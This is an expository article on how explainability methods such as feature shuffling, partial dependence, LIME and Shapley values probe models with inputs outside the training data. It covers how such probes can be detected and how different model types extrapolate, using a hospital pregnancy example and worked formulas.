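# Probing machine-learning models outside the training distribution

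## Background: asking a model about inputs it has never seen

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that aims to make complex models' predictions understandable to people. Random forests, neural networks and similar models can predict very well, but their internal calculations are far too long for anyone to read. Many explanation methods therefore look only at how the output changes when an analyst changes the inputs and runs the model again. Such a query is called a probe, and its purpose is to learn how the fitted model behaves rather than to use the prediction. Probes take little computation and most work on any model, but the changed inputs often look nothing like the training data.

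*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a hospital model that predicts length of stay from patient records, including sex and pregnancy status. To measure how much the model relies on pregnancy status, an analyst can shuffle that column among the patients, leave the other columns unchanged, and see how much worse the predictions get. But the shuffle assigns pregnancy status regardless of sex, so if the hospital treats as many men as women, the model makes predictions for pregnant men about as often as for pregnant women.

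Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, half of them women, and 40 of the women are pregnant. Shuffling pregnancy status assigns about 20 of the 40 pregnancies to men. The shuffle changes pregnancy status in only about 77 rows, and the others get the same prediction as before and add nothing to the score. So although the pregnant men are only 2% of all rows, they are roughly a quarter of the rows that determine the score, and the hospital has no record of any such patient.

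### What the data pin down

The model still returns a number for the pregnant man, rather than an error message, because a fitted model is a function $f$ with a value at every possible input. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write it as $f: \mathcal{X} \to \mathbb{R}$, where $\mathcal{X}$ is the whole input space, in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its input features. They define the probability distribution of the data over $\mathcal{X}$ separately. This separation matters because a learning algorithm picks $f$ to make its average loss (a chosen measure of its error) small on a finite list of examples, and those examples constrain $f$ only in their vicinity. Elsewhere, the value of $f$ depends on how the learning method fills the gaps.

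The training distribution is the probability distribution that produced the training examples. Its support is the smallest closed region of input space that contains all of the probability. In the hospital example, pregnant women and non-pregnant men and women are inside the support, and pregnant men are outside it. A pregnant woman of 52 is also inside the support, but the training set may well contain none. For probes, extrapolation means prediction at an input in a region with little or no training data, so it covers both the 52-year-old pregnant woman and the pregnant man.

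One might expect a good test score to offer some protection. Analysts normally judge a model by its accuracy on held-out data, meaning examples that the learning algorithm did not use, since a model can fit the noise in its own training examples and look better than it is. These held-out examples usually come from the training distribution too; Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, call this a standard assumption of machine learning. The test score is then an estimate of the expected loss

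$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big],$$

where $P$ is the distribution of inputs $X$ and true outcomes $Y$, and $L$ is the loss. A region to which $P$ gives no probability contributes nothing to $R(f)$, whatever $f$ returns there. Someone could alter the hospital's model so that it predicted a stay of nine thousand days for every pregnant man, and the test score would not move.

What carries the shuffled rows out of the data is dependence among the features. Features are dependent when the values of some carry information about others, as height does about weight. In symbols, write $x_j$ for one feature and $x_{-j}$ for all the rest; they are dependent when

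$$P(x_j, x_{-j}) \neq P(x_j)\,P(x_{-j}).$$

Shuffling a column amounts to sampling from the right-hand side. If the features are independent, the two sides are equal and a shuffled row is as realistic as an original one. If they are dependent, the product can assign substantial probability to rows that have almost none under the real distribution. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of rows that shuffling can create, including retired children and people who graduated from high school before they were born.

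Dependence between features comes in degrees, though, and most cases are less clear-cut than the pregnant man. Hooker and Mentch plot 200 simulated points with two features that both range from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.9. The points cluster along the diagonal of the square. Shuffling one feature spreads them over the whole square, including the two corners where one feature is high and the other is low. These corners are technically in the support, because the simulated distribution gives every part of the square some probability. But their probability is so low that a model fitted to 200 points has almost no data there, so probing it in these corners is nearly as bad as probing it with impossible inputs.

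Images are a more extreme case. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, ask the reader to imagine setting every pixel at random, repeatedly, until a person accepts the result as a natural image. In practice this never happens, because natural images occupy a vanishingly small part of the space of pixel values. According to the manifold hypothesis, data with $D$ measured values per example lie on, or close to, a smooth surface with far fewer than $D$ dimensions. This surface is called the data manifold; points on it are "on-manifold" and all others are "off-manifold". Studies of common image datasets estimate that the manifold has orders of magnitude fewer dimensions than the images have pixels. An exact surface is an idealisation, and a weaker version of the hypothesis requires only that the data concentrate around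 the surface.

The data manifold is what strong dependence looks like when there are many features. As *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) points out, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, which draws images towards the set where the two values are equal, and data with independent features cannot satisfy the manifold hypothesis at all. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, count the restrictions. If $d$ hidden factors generate $n$ features with little noise, then an example can move in only $d$ directions and remain realistic, so the features must satisfy $n-d$ constraints of the form

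$$\Psi_k(x_1, \dots, x_n) = 0.$$

The hospital data satisfy a crude constraint of the same form, which is that "pregnant" times "male" equals zero, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. An image with thousands of pixels satisfies thousands of such constraints, so editing it without regard to them will almost certainly break a few.

### Where the common methods send their queries

Permutation importance is the shuffling procedure from the hospital. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, and analysts now use it with every sort of model. Let $x_i$ be the features of example $i$, $y_i$ its true outcome, and $x_i^{\pi,j}$ the same example after a random shuffle $\pi$ of feature $j$. The importance of the feature is the rise in average loss over the $N$ examples:

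$$\mathrm{PI}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big).$$

Each query combines one patient's value of feature $j$ with another patient's values of all the other features, so the combination may not occur in any real patient.

A partial dependence plot, which Jerome Friedman proposed in the same year, shows how the average prediction changes with a feature. The analyst picks a value $v$, writes it into feature $j$ of every example, averages the predictions, and repeats this for a range of values:

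$$\mathrm{PD}_j(v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f\big(x_i^{v,j}\big),$$

where $x_i^{v,j}$ is example $i$ with feature $j$ set to $v$. Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves are the separate terms $f(x_i^{v,j})$, one curve per example, before the averaging. In the hospital, the point of the plot for "pregnant" comes from declaring all 1,000 patients pregnant, 500 men included, and the average gives each of those men the same weight as any woman.

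Partial dependence can also go wrong when features are independent. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) observe in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* that analysts often choose evenly spaced values $v$ between the feature's minimum and maximum. If the feature is income and the data contain a few millionaires, most of these values fall in the gap between the millionaires and everyone else. Shuffling avoids this problem because it only reuses values that occur in the data.

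Other methods, such as LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), explain one prediction at a time. LIME makes many altered copies of an example, obtains the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's weights are the explanation. LIME alters a text by deleting randomly selected words and a photograph by blanking out patches. Rahnama and Boström used a statistical test to check whether such copies and real training examples share a distribution. With samples of 20 or more, the test rejected a common distribution for all 717 newsgroup documents they explained and in all 188 image cases. But the test cannot distinguish unrealistic samples from samples that are merely alike, because altered copies of a single photograph would differ as a group from a varied set of photographs even if every copy looked natural. The altered texts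 do seem unrealistic, however, since few training documents resemble a newsgroup post with half its words missing.

Methods based on Shapley values, a concept from game theory, treat the features of an example as becoming known one at a time. They average the change in the prediction when a feature becomes known over all possible orders. The model needs a complete input at every step, so the features that are still unknown must be filled in. The usual implementation takes their values from other examples in the data, regardless of the known features. Frye and colleagues call the results splices and show a few for a handwritten digit, with some pixels from the digit under study and the rest from other digits. The composites are not recognisable handwriting. An alternative is to fill in values that fit the known features. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two approaches agree only if the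 features are independent.

Counterfactual explanations take the form "the bank would have granted the loan if your income had been 5,000 higher". An algorithm looks for an input close to the real one that receives the desired prediction. This input can still be outside the training distribution. For example, the closest input to a male patient's record with a longer predicted hospital stay might be the same record with pregnancy added.

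Integrated gradients, a method for neural networks and other differentiable models, compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, such as an all-black image. It adds up the gradients of $f$, meaning the rates at which the output responds to each feature, along the straight line

$$x' + \alpha(x - x'), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The points on the line between a black baseline and the photograph are darkened copies of the photograph. Slightly dark photographs are common, but the copies near the baseline are almost black. For the hospital's records, such a line would pass through records where pregnancy is halfway between yes and no, which is impossible for a real patient.

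Activation maximisation goes furthest from the training data. To find out what a single unit in a neural network responds to, the analyst uses the gradient to adjust an input step by step until the unit's response is as strong as possible. Unless the analyst adds a restriction, nothing in the procedure keeps the input close to a real image.

### The disagreement over such queries

Freiesleben and König (2023) discuss much the same methods in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, which catalogues what they see as misconceptions in explainable AI (XAI). They write that the problem is "not THAT the model is probed, but WHERE", namely in regions where it has to extrapolate. Models trained on the same data that perform about equally well on a test set can disagree in those regions. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) add that a model in use will probably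 never receive the combinations of values that shuffling creates.

The opposing view is that $f$ has a definite value for the pregnant man, as it does for any other input, so anyone who wants to know what this particular function does can evaluate it there. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compared the two ways of filling in unknown features for Shapley values and introduced the names since used for the dispute. They hold that the choice depends on whether one wants to explain a particular model or the correlations in the data. Freiesleben and König accept that queries outside the data give an analyst extra information about the model, which can help with debugging or robustness checks. But they think that for most other purposes, people want to know how the model behaves where it is at least supposed to be competent.

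## Checking whether a probe leaves the data

An analyst can check whether a probe leaves the data before looking at the model's outputs, because the check only compares the probe with the training inputs. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, write that masking parts of a recording often takes it off the data manifold and makes the model's output unreliable. Whether a particular probe leaves the data depends on how the analyst defines the data's boundary. Common choices are the limits of each feature's range, the convex hull of the training points, and the places where the data become sparse.

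### Range and convex hull

The range check flags a probe if any feature falls outside its range in the training data. It flags a patient aged 140 but never a shuffled row, because shuffling only reuses values from real rows. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022), in *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?*, imagine a medical training set in which ages run from 25 to 60 but all Hispanic patients are between 30 and 40. A Hispanic patient of 50 passes the range check, although the data contain no Hispanic patient that old.

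The convex hull takes combinations of features into account. It is the set of all weighted averages of the training points, so in two dimensions it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. The political scientists King and Zeng, in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (2006), call a prediction interpolation if the input lies inside the hull and extrapolation if it lies outside. Constructing the hull is hopeless with many features, since the number of its faces can grow as $n^{k/2}$ for $n$ examples and $k$ features. King and Zeng avoid this by asking a linear programming solver only whether weights $\gamma_i$ exist such that

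$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma_i x_i, \qquad \gamma_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}\gamma_i = 1.$$

If there are no such weights, $x$ is outside the hull. The calculation takes seconds even with a very large number of features.

The pregnant man fails this test. With "male" and "pregnant" each coded as 1 or 0, the sum of the two values is at most 1 for every real patient, and therefore for every weighted average of patients. For the pregnant man, the sum is 2. King and Zeng applied the test to data on countries. Canada as an autocracy in 1996, with its other variables unchanged, was outside the hull. Poland as an autocracy in 1990 was inside, because the data include autocracies that otherwise resemble Poland.

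The convex hull of the training data can contain large empty regions. Suppose the data are daily weather records from a northern city, with the day of the year and the temperature as features. A freezing day in early July is inside the hull even if July has never been cold, because it is halfway between a freezing day at the start of January and one at the end of December.

To find gaps in the data, King and Zeng also measure distance, using a method based on work by the statistician J. C. Gower. It takes the difference between two records on each feature, divides it by the feature's range, and averages the results. They then calculate how much of the data is close to the probe, meaning within roughly the average distance between two records. About a quarter of their data were that close to Hungary as a full democracy in 1989, and essentially none were that close to a democratic Saudi Arabia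 in 1996. However, because the measure averages over all features, a single contradiction may barely affect it. In a hospital dataset with 50 features, changing a man's record to say he is pregnant moves it only 1/50 of the maximum distance.

### Why the hull test fails in high dimension

A point is outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training point in at least one direction, where a direction can be any weighted sum of the features. With hundreds of features there are so many directions that almost every new point sets a record in one of them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a $d$-dimensional ball. As $d$ grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of $N$ earlier points tends to

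$$1 \ \text{ if } N > \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}, \qquad 0 \ \text{ if } N < \frac{2^{d/2}}{d}.$$

The theorem holds in the limit of large $d$, but as a rough guide, the threshold is about 670,000 points in 50 dimensions and 11 trillion in 100.

New images can fall outside the hull of the training data even if, as the manifold hypothesis holds, images have far fewer degrees of freedom than pixels, because the manifold is curved. A circle is one-dimensional, yet no point on it lies in the hull of other points on it. Simulations by Balestriero and colleagues show that the relevant dimension is that of the smallest flat space containing the data. They also tested the internal representation of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network summarises each image in 512 numbers, of which they kept a random 10, 20 or 30. The hull of the training images contained 90%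 of test images with 10 numbers, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30.

Tables with fewer features have the same problem to a lesser degree. Yousefzadeh and Cao found that 52% of the test records in a census dataset and 54% in a credit dataset with 23 features were outside the hull of the training records. The share was 15% in a dataset of about a million medical records, also with 23 features. These were ordinary held-out records, so a hull test would reject about half of the real records in the first two datasets. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) calls the test useless when features outnumber examples, because a new point will then almost never be inside the hull.

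Balestriero and colleagues conclude that extrapolating outside the hull of the training data is not necessarily something to avoid, since the best image models do it all the time and perform very well. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes that models extrapolate all the time. He found that most test points were inside the hull of the training points in the last hidden layer of typical networks. He also found that closeness to the training data tracked accuracy better than hull membership did. Cao and Yousefzadeh (2022), in *Clueless AI*, argue that extrapolation isn't necessarily trivial just because it is frequent, and point out that many datasets have fewer than 100 features. Being outside the hull can be meaningful. For example, one medical record outside it belonged to an underweight man with a kidney filtration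 rate of 5, where anything below 60 indicates disease. The nearest point in the hull had a rate of 88.

The high-dimensional result is a good reason to distrust the hull test, but it does little to defend probes such as shuffling, because the objection to them is about regions with little or no data. The test score covers a test photograph outside the hull, which still comes from the training distribution, but it does not cover the pregnant man. Extrapolation is therefore not always bad if it means leaving the hull. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, also prefer to define extrapolation by low density, because the hull can contain empty areas.

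### Mahalanobis distance, with a worked example

The Mahalanobis distance is the simplest check that takes correlation into account. It measures how far a point is from the mean of the data, in units of the data's own spread in that direction:

$$d(x)^2 = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the vector of feature means and $\Sigma$ the matrix of variances and covariances. The analyst estimates both from the training data, computes $d$ for held-out real examples, picks a cut-off that 99% of them stay below, and flags every probe beyond it.

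Suppose that two features $a$ and $b$ are standard normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that their correlation is 0.9. Then the formula becomes

$$d^2 = \frac{a^2 - 1.8ab + b^2}{0.19} = \frac{(a+b)^2}{3.8} + \frac{(a-b)^2}{0.2}.$$

The denominators on the right are the variances of the sum and the difference. The difference has a small variance because the features usually move together.

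- For (1.5, 1.5), the sum is 3 and the difference 0, so $d^2 = 9/3.8 \approx 2.37$ and $d \approx 1.5$.
- For (1.5, −1.5), the sum is 0 and the difference 3, so $d^2 = 9/0.2 = 45$ and $d \approx 6.7$.

Each coordinate of both points is ordinary on its own, since about 13% of standard normal values are further from zero than 1.5. For two normal features, the probability that $d^2$ exceeds a value $c$ is $e^{-c/2}$. About 31% of real points therefore have a larger $d^2$ than (1.5, 1.5), but only one in six billion has a larger $d^2$ than (1.5, −1.5).

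The same formula gives the 99% cut-off, $d^2 = -2\ln 0.01 \approx 9.21$, which is an ellipse with its long axis along the diagonal. Shuffling one feature makes $a$ and $b$ independent, and their sum and difference then both have variance 2. With $u$ and $v$ for two independent standard normal variables, a shuffled point is outside the ellipse if

$$\frac{u^2}{1.9} + \frac{v^2}{0.1} > 9.21.$$

Without the first term, the condition is $|v| > 0.96$, which has a probability of 33.7%. Numerical integration with both terms gives 35.2%, so about 35% of the shuffled points fall outside the ellipse that contains 99% of the real ones. With a correlation of 0.5 instead of 0.9, the share would be about 4%.

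The Mahalanobis distance works this well because the data in the example are normally distributed. It fails on the weather data, where day and temperature are almost uncorrelated over the year. July is in the middle of the year, so a freezing day in July gets a *smaller* distance than a freezing day in January. The Mahalanobis distance also works poorly with yes/no features. In the hospital with 500 men, 460 non-pregnant women and 40 pregnant women, the distance is 5.3 for a pregnant man and 4.9 for a pregnant woman, and both values mostly reflect how rare pregnancy is.

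### Density estimates

A density estimate can follow the shape of the data more closely. The analyst can make one by placing a small bump on every training point and adding up the bumps, or by training a neural network to estimate the density. The analyst then finds the density that 99% of held-out real examples exceed, and flags any probe with a lower density. With enough data, this would flag the freezing day in July.

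*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) tested several kinds of neural density model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models assigned higher density to photographs of house numbers than to their own training images.

Better models would not entirely solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that even the exact density gives different outliers when the analyst rewrites the same data in different units. If $g$ is an invertible change of a feature, such as taking its logarithm, the density changes by a factor that depends on how much $g$ stretches the scale at that point:

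$$p_{g(X)}(g(x)) = p_X(x)\,\left|\frac{dg}{dx}\right|^{-1}.$$

If the logarithm of income follows a bell curve, a tenth of the median income and ten times the median have equal density on the logarithmic scale. In dollars, the density at the lower income is 100 times as high. A density threshold could therefore flag only the higher income in dollars but would treat the two alike in logarithms. The data don't determine which scale is right. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that analysts need to state their assumptions about what counts as unusual.

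In high dimensions, a probe can also leave the data by moving towards the centre. A normal distribution with $D$ independent standard features has its highest density at the centre, but nearly all of its points lie about $\sqrt{D}$ away from it. With 10,000 features, real points are about 100 units out and there are none near the centre. A probe that replaces many features with their averages moves towards this empty centre, and neither a density threshold nor a Mahalanobis cut-off will flag it. Flagging unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones would help in this case, though Le Lan and Dinh show that such a test also depends on the choice of scale.

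### Training a classifier to recognise real points

Scholbeck and colleagues describe a method that Giles Hooker proposed in 2004, which turns the question into a classification problem. The analyst

1. labels the training examples "real";
2. draws an equal number of artificial points uniformly from the box defined by the features' ranges, and labels them "artificial";
3. trains a classifier to tell the two apart;
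4. runs each probe through the classifier, and flags those more likely to be artificial.

The classifier estimates

$$R(x) = \frac{U(x)}{U(x) + P(x)},$$

where $U$ is the uniform density and $P$ the density of the data, and the rule flags points with $R(x) > 0.5$. In the example with correlation 0.9 and a box from −3 to 3 on each side, $R$ is 0.20 at (1.5, 1.5) and almost exactly 1 at (1.5, −1.5).

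The share of real points flagged by a cut-off of 0.5 depends on the size of the box. It is 7.6% with this box and 1.9% with a box twice as wide in each direction, because $U$ is smaller everywhere. The analyst can avoid this by setting the cut-off from held-out real data. A harder problem is that a uniform sample leaves most of a high-dimensional box empty, so few artificial points fall near the edge of the data, where they are needed to train the classifier. Hooker's remedy was a type of decision tree that calculates the expected number of uniform points in each region from its volume, instead of drawing any.

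Another remedy is to use the probes themselves as the artificial class, so that the classifier is trained on the regions the probes actually reach. Some probes are realistic, and the classifier cannot distinguish these from real examples, so a predicted probability near one half suggests that a probe resembles the data.

### Testing the whole set of probes

Two-sample tests check whether two sets of points could come from the same distribution. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several of them for detecting changes in a model's incoming data, and the same procedures work with probes in place of new data.

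The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes one feature at a time and finds the largest gap between its cumulative distributions in the two samples. With $K$ features, the analyst compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/K$ to allow for the number of tests. This method cannot detect shuffling, which leaves each feature's own distribution unchanged. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this limitation with two normal features whose correlation changed from 0 to 0.2. Even with 50,000 points from each distribution, the tests gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60.

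The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) looks at all features together. It uses a similarity score $\kappa$ that is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 with distance, and compares the similarity within each set to the similarity between them:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\kappa(X,X') + \mathbb{E}\,\kappa(Z,Z') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\kappa(X,Z),$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are real points and $Z$ and $Z'$ are probes. To get a p-value, the analyst reassigns the labels "real" and "probe" at random many times and counts how often the result is at least as large. Rabanser and colleagues note that such tests lose power when there are many features. They got the best results on images by first reducing each image to the outputs of a trained classifier. But a reduction can discard exactly the features that changed, and *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026)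 warns that the verdict can depend on the representation.

The third option is again a classifier. The analyst trains it on half of the real points and half of the probes, then uses a binomial test to check whether its accuracy on the other halves is better than chance. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) reports that such classifiers have detected shifts more accurately than MMD, and that their sensitivity depends on the number of samples.

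The hospital example shows how much that number can matter. Suppose the classifier sees only sex and pregnancy, and has to distinguish 1,000 real rows from 1,000 rows with pregnancy shuffled. The real rows include 40 pregnant women and no pregnant men, while the shuffled rows include about 20 of each. The other 96% of rows are non-pregnant men and women, split almost the same way in both sets. Even the best possible classifier is therefore right for only about 52% of rows. With 1,000 held-out rows, that is 1.3 standard errors above chance, so the test will probably find no significant difference, even though pregnant men make up a quarter of the rows that determine the importance score.

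A rejection also does not show which probes are at fault or how many. Rabanser and colleagues suggest ranking the points by the classifier's confidence and having a person inspect those at the top. In the hospital example, the pregnant men rank first even when the test does not reject, because no real row has that combination. The analyst can then check whether refitted models disagree about them, or switch to a sampling method that does not create them.

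## What different models return where they have no data

When a probe lies outside the training data, the answer depends mainly on how that type of model fills gaps. In the hospital example, suppose the average stay is 6 days for men, 5 for women who are not pregnant and 3 for pregnant women. Many types of model can reproduce these three averages exactly, yet their predictions for the pregnant man range from 3 to 6 days.

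### Linear models and trees

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so its predictions form a plane that continues in every direction. The only plane through the three averages is

$$f = 5 + 1\cdot\text{male} - 2\cdot\text{pregnant},$$

which gives the pregnant man 4 days. No man in the data had his stay shortened by pregnancy. The two-day reduction comes from the assumption that a feature has the same effect whatever the other features are. An analyst could relax the assumption by adding a term for the product of "male" and "pregnant", but the product is zero for every real patient, so any weight on it fits the data equally well. A weight of 10 would give the pregnant man 14 days. Ridge regression, a common variant that penalises large weights, would set this one to zero.

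A decision tree sorts examples with a series of yes/no questions and returns the average outcome of the training examples in the final group, or leaf. If the first question is about sex, all men land in one leaf. The tree cannot divide them by pregnancy, because none of them is pregnant, so it returns 6 days for the pregnant man. If the first question is about pregnancy, he lands among the pregnant women and gets 3 days. A random forest averages many trees. Each tree uses a random sample of the examples and picks each question from a random subset of the features. If that subset is a single feature, about half of the trees start with sex and half with pregnancy, and the forest returns about 4.5 days.

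Trees are also flat beyond the edge of the data. If a tree's highest question about age is "over 80?", patients aged 85 and 140 get the same prediction, other things being equal. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) points out that a forest's prediction is always a weighted average of the training outcomes,

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i(x)\,y_i, \qquad w_i(x) \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i(x) = 1,$$

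so it never exceeds the highest outcome in the training data or falls below the lowest. In *Beyond the exoplanet mass-radius relation* (2019), a forest predicts the radius of a planet from properties such as its star's temperature. For the planet TOI-163 b, the predicted radius stays constant for any stellar temperature below 4,500 K, including temperatures outside the training range. This flat line is no evidence that temperature stops mattering there.

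*Why Don't Machine Learning Models Extrapolate?*, a blog post on drug discovery, compares three types of model in a small experiment. Each was trained to predict molecular weight from chemical structure on 750 molecules with weights below 400, then tested on 250 with weights between 500 and 800. LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, almost never predicted a weight above 400, and its predictions had no correlation with the true weights. A neural network did no better. Linear regression did extrapolate to the heavier molecules, which makes sense because a molecule's weight is the sum of the weights of its parts.

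### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process starts from a prior, which is an assumption about the function before any data: its average value $m$, how far it typically strays from $m$, and how similar its values are at different inputs. A kernel $k(x,x')$ expresses this similarity. The prediction is

$$f(x) = m + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i\, k(x, x_i),$$

where the data determine the weights $\alpha_i$. The usual Gaussian kernel is proportional to $e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/2\ell^2}$, and the length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity fades. At a distance of $3\ell$ it has fallen to about 1% of its maximum. Far from all training points, the sum therefore vanishes and the prediction returns to $m$. As *Optimising Inflationary Features the Bayesian Way* (2021) notes, the model's stated uncertainty also returns to the width of the prior, which gives the analyst a warning that trees and linear models lack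 in their basic form.

*Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* (2021) illustrates this with noisy measurements of a sloping line plus a wave at 15 points between −1 and 1. The prediction follows the curve near those points. It reverts to the prior mean of zero many length scales away, although the true line keeps rising or falling.

In the hospital example, let $m$ be the overall average stay of 5.42 days and ignore noise. With a length scale of 0.5, the Gaussian process predicts a stay of about 5.2 days for the pregnant man. With a very long length scale, it predicts about 4 days, as the linear model does. Both settings fit the data exactly.

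Other kernels give different predictions beyond the data. *Inference at the data's edge* (2024) combines the Gaussian kernel with periodic and polynomial kernels, so the prediction can repeat a cycle or continue a trend. *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026) estimates the prior from earlier examples of the same kind of process, so extrapolation follows patterns from those examples. In both cases, the extrapolation comes from knowledge the analyst supplies in addition to the training data.

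### Neural networks

Each layer of a neural network computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a fixed function, the activation, to each sum. The most common simple activation is the ReLU, $\max(0,z)$, which is straight except for one bend. A ReLU network therefore divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each. A straight line outwards from the origin eventually enters a region it never leaves, and from there the prediction changes at a constant rate.

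This argument does not reveal how far out the straight part begins. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a result about the distance. Let $v$ be a direction, $t$ the distance travelled along it and $h>0$ a further step. Their Theorem 1 states that there is a constant slope $\beta_v$ such that

$$\left|\frac{f\big((t+h)v\big) - f(tv)}{h} - \beta_v\right| < \epsilon \qquad \text{once } t = O(1/\epsilon).$$

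The deviation from a straight line shrinks at a rate of $O(1/t)$, so doubling the distance $t$ roughly halves the bound on the deviation. The slope depends on the training data and the direction. The theorem assumes a two-layer network with squared-error loss in the "neural tangent kernel regime", in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights of a certain scale and is trained by gradient descent in infinitesimal steps.

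Real networks meet none of the assumptions about width and step size, so Xu and colleagues also trained ordinary networks of various depths, widths and learning rates. They fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range, and $R^2$ was always above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. The predictions often became straight close to the training data. For example, if such a network learns $y=x^2$ on inputs from −1 to 1, its slope is about 2 at $x=1$, and continuing at that slope gives roughly 5 at $x=3$, where the correct value is 9. In the experiments, networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. With suitable settings, they succeeded on the sum of absolute values, which is straight along every line from the origin.

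If the true function is linear, a linear continuation is correct only when the network has learned the right slope in each direction. Theorem 2 gives a sufficient condition for this. Suppose the true function is $g(x)=\beta^\top x$, and the support of the training distribution contains a connected set that every ray from the origin meets. Then, under the same assumptions about the network as before, its prediction converges in probability to $g(x)$ at every $x$, including outside the data, as the number of examples grows. In the experiments, errors were much larger when the training data had only positive values for some features or a constant value for one feature.

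Dependent features can violate this condition. Xu and colleagues mention photographs in which camels appear only in deserts, so some combinations of features are missing. The hospital data violate it too, because no patient lies in the direction "male and pregnant" from a non-pregnant woman. Shuffling produces such missing combinations, so Theorem 2 offers no guarantee for the shuffled rows even where the true function is linear.

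Other activations lead to other shapes. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) proves that networks with the S-shaped tanh activation approach a constant far from the origin. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, argue that such networks approach that constant exponentially fast if they have one input and one output. A single unit with the smooth GELU activation levels off on one side and approaches a sloped line on the other, but Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, measured a whole GELU network and found that it diverged on both sides.

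Layer normalisation rescales the numbers inside a network, separately for each input, to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a huge input no longer produces huge numbers in later layers. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) showed that the expected prediction of an infinitely wide network without layer normalisation grows without limit for some training sets, but that a single such layer anywhere in the network keeps it bounded for every training set and every input.

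They explain this with the Gaussian process formula, a weighted sum over training points, because the expected prediction of an infinitely wide network is that of a Gaussian process with a particular kernel. For an ordinary ReLU network this kernel grows with the size of the input, so the influence of the training points never fades. With layer normalisation the kernel levels off. Guo, He and Morel (2026) derive a similar sum for finite networks in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*. In their formula, two inputs count as similar if small weight changes would affect the network's predictions for both in a similar way, so a training point can influence the prediction for an input that looks very different.

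Ziomek and colleagues also tested finite networks on 45,730 protein records. They trained on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and predicted a structural measure for larger ones. On held-out smaller proteins, networks with and without layer normalisation had an $R^2$ of about 0.6. On the larger proteins, $R^2$ was 0.50 with layer normalisation and 0.31 without it. Boosted trees did best on the smaller proteins, at 0.61, but fell to 0.27 on the larger ones. Ziomek and colleagues note, however, that a bounded prediction would be wrong for data that follow a rising line.

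### Confidence far from the data

A classifier usually turns one score $f_k(x)$ per class into probabilities with the softmax formula

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r(x)}}.$$

In a ReLU network, the class scores eventually become linear along each line from the origin, generally with different slopes, so the gaps between them keep growing. Suppose there are two classes and the gap is half the distance from the origin. The preferred class then has a probability of 73% at a distance of 2, 99.3% at 10, and 99.995% at 20. The classifier's confidence rises even though it has no training data at any of these distances. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, behaves the same way.

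Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for a ReLU network of any depth and almost every input $x$, the confidence at $\alpha x$ tends to 1 as $\alpha$ grows. The proof requires that no two class scores have identical slopes in the outer regions, which they consider a very mild condition, and it assumes nothing about how the network was trained. They also considered radial basis function networks, whose scores are sums of Gaussian bumps centred on the training points. Far from the data, all the scores fade to zero, so each of the $K$ classes gets a probability close to $1/K$.

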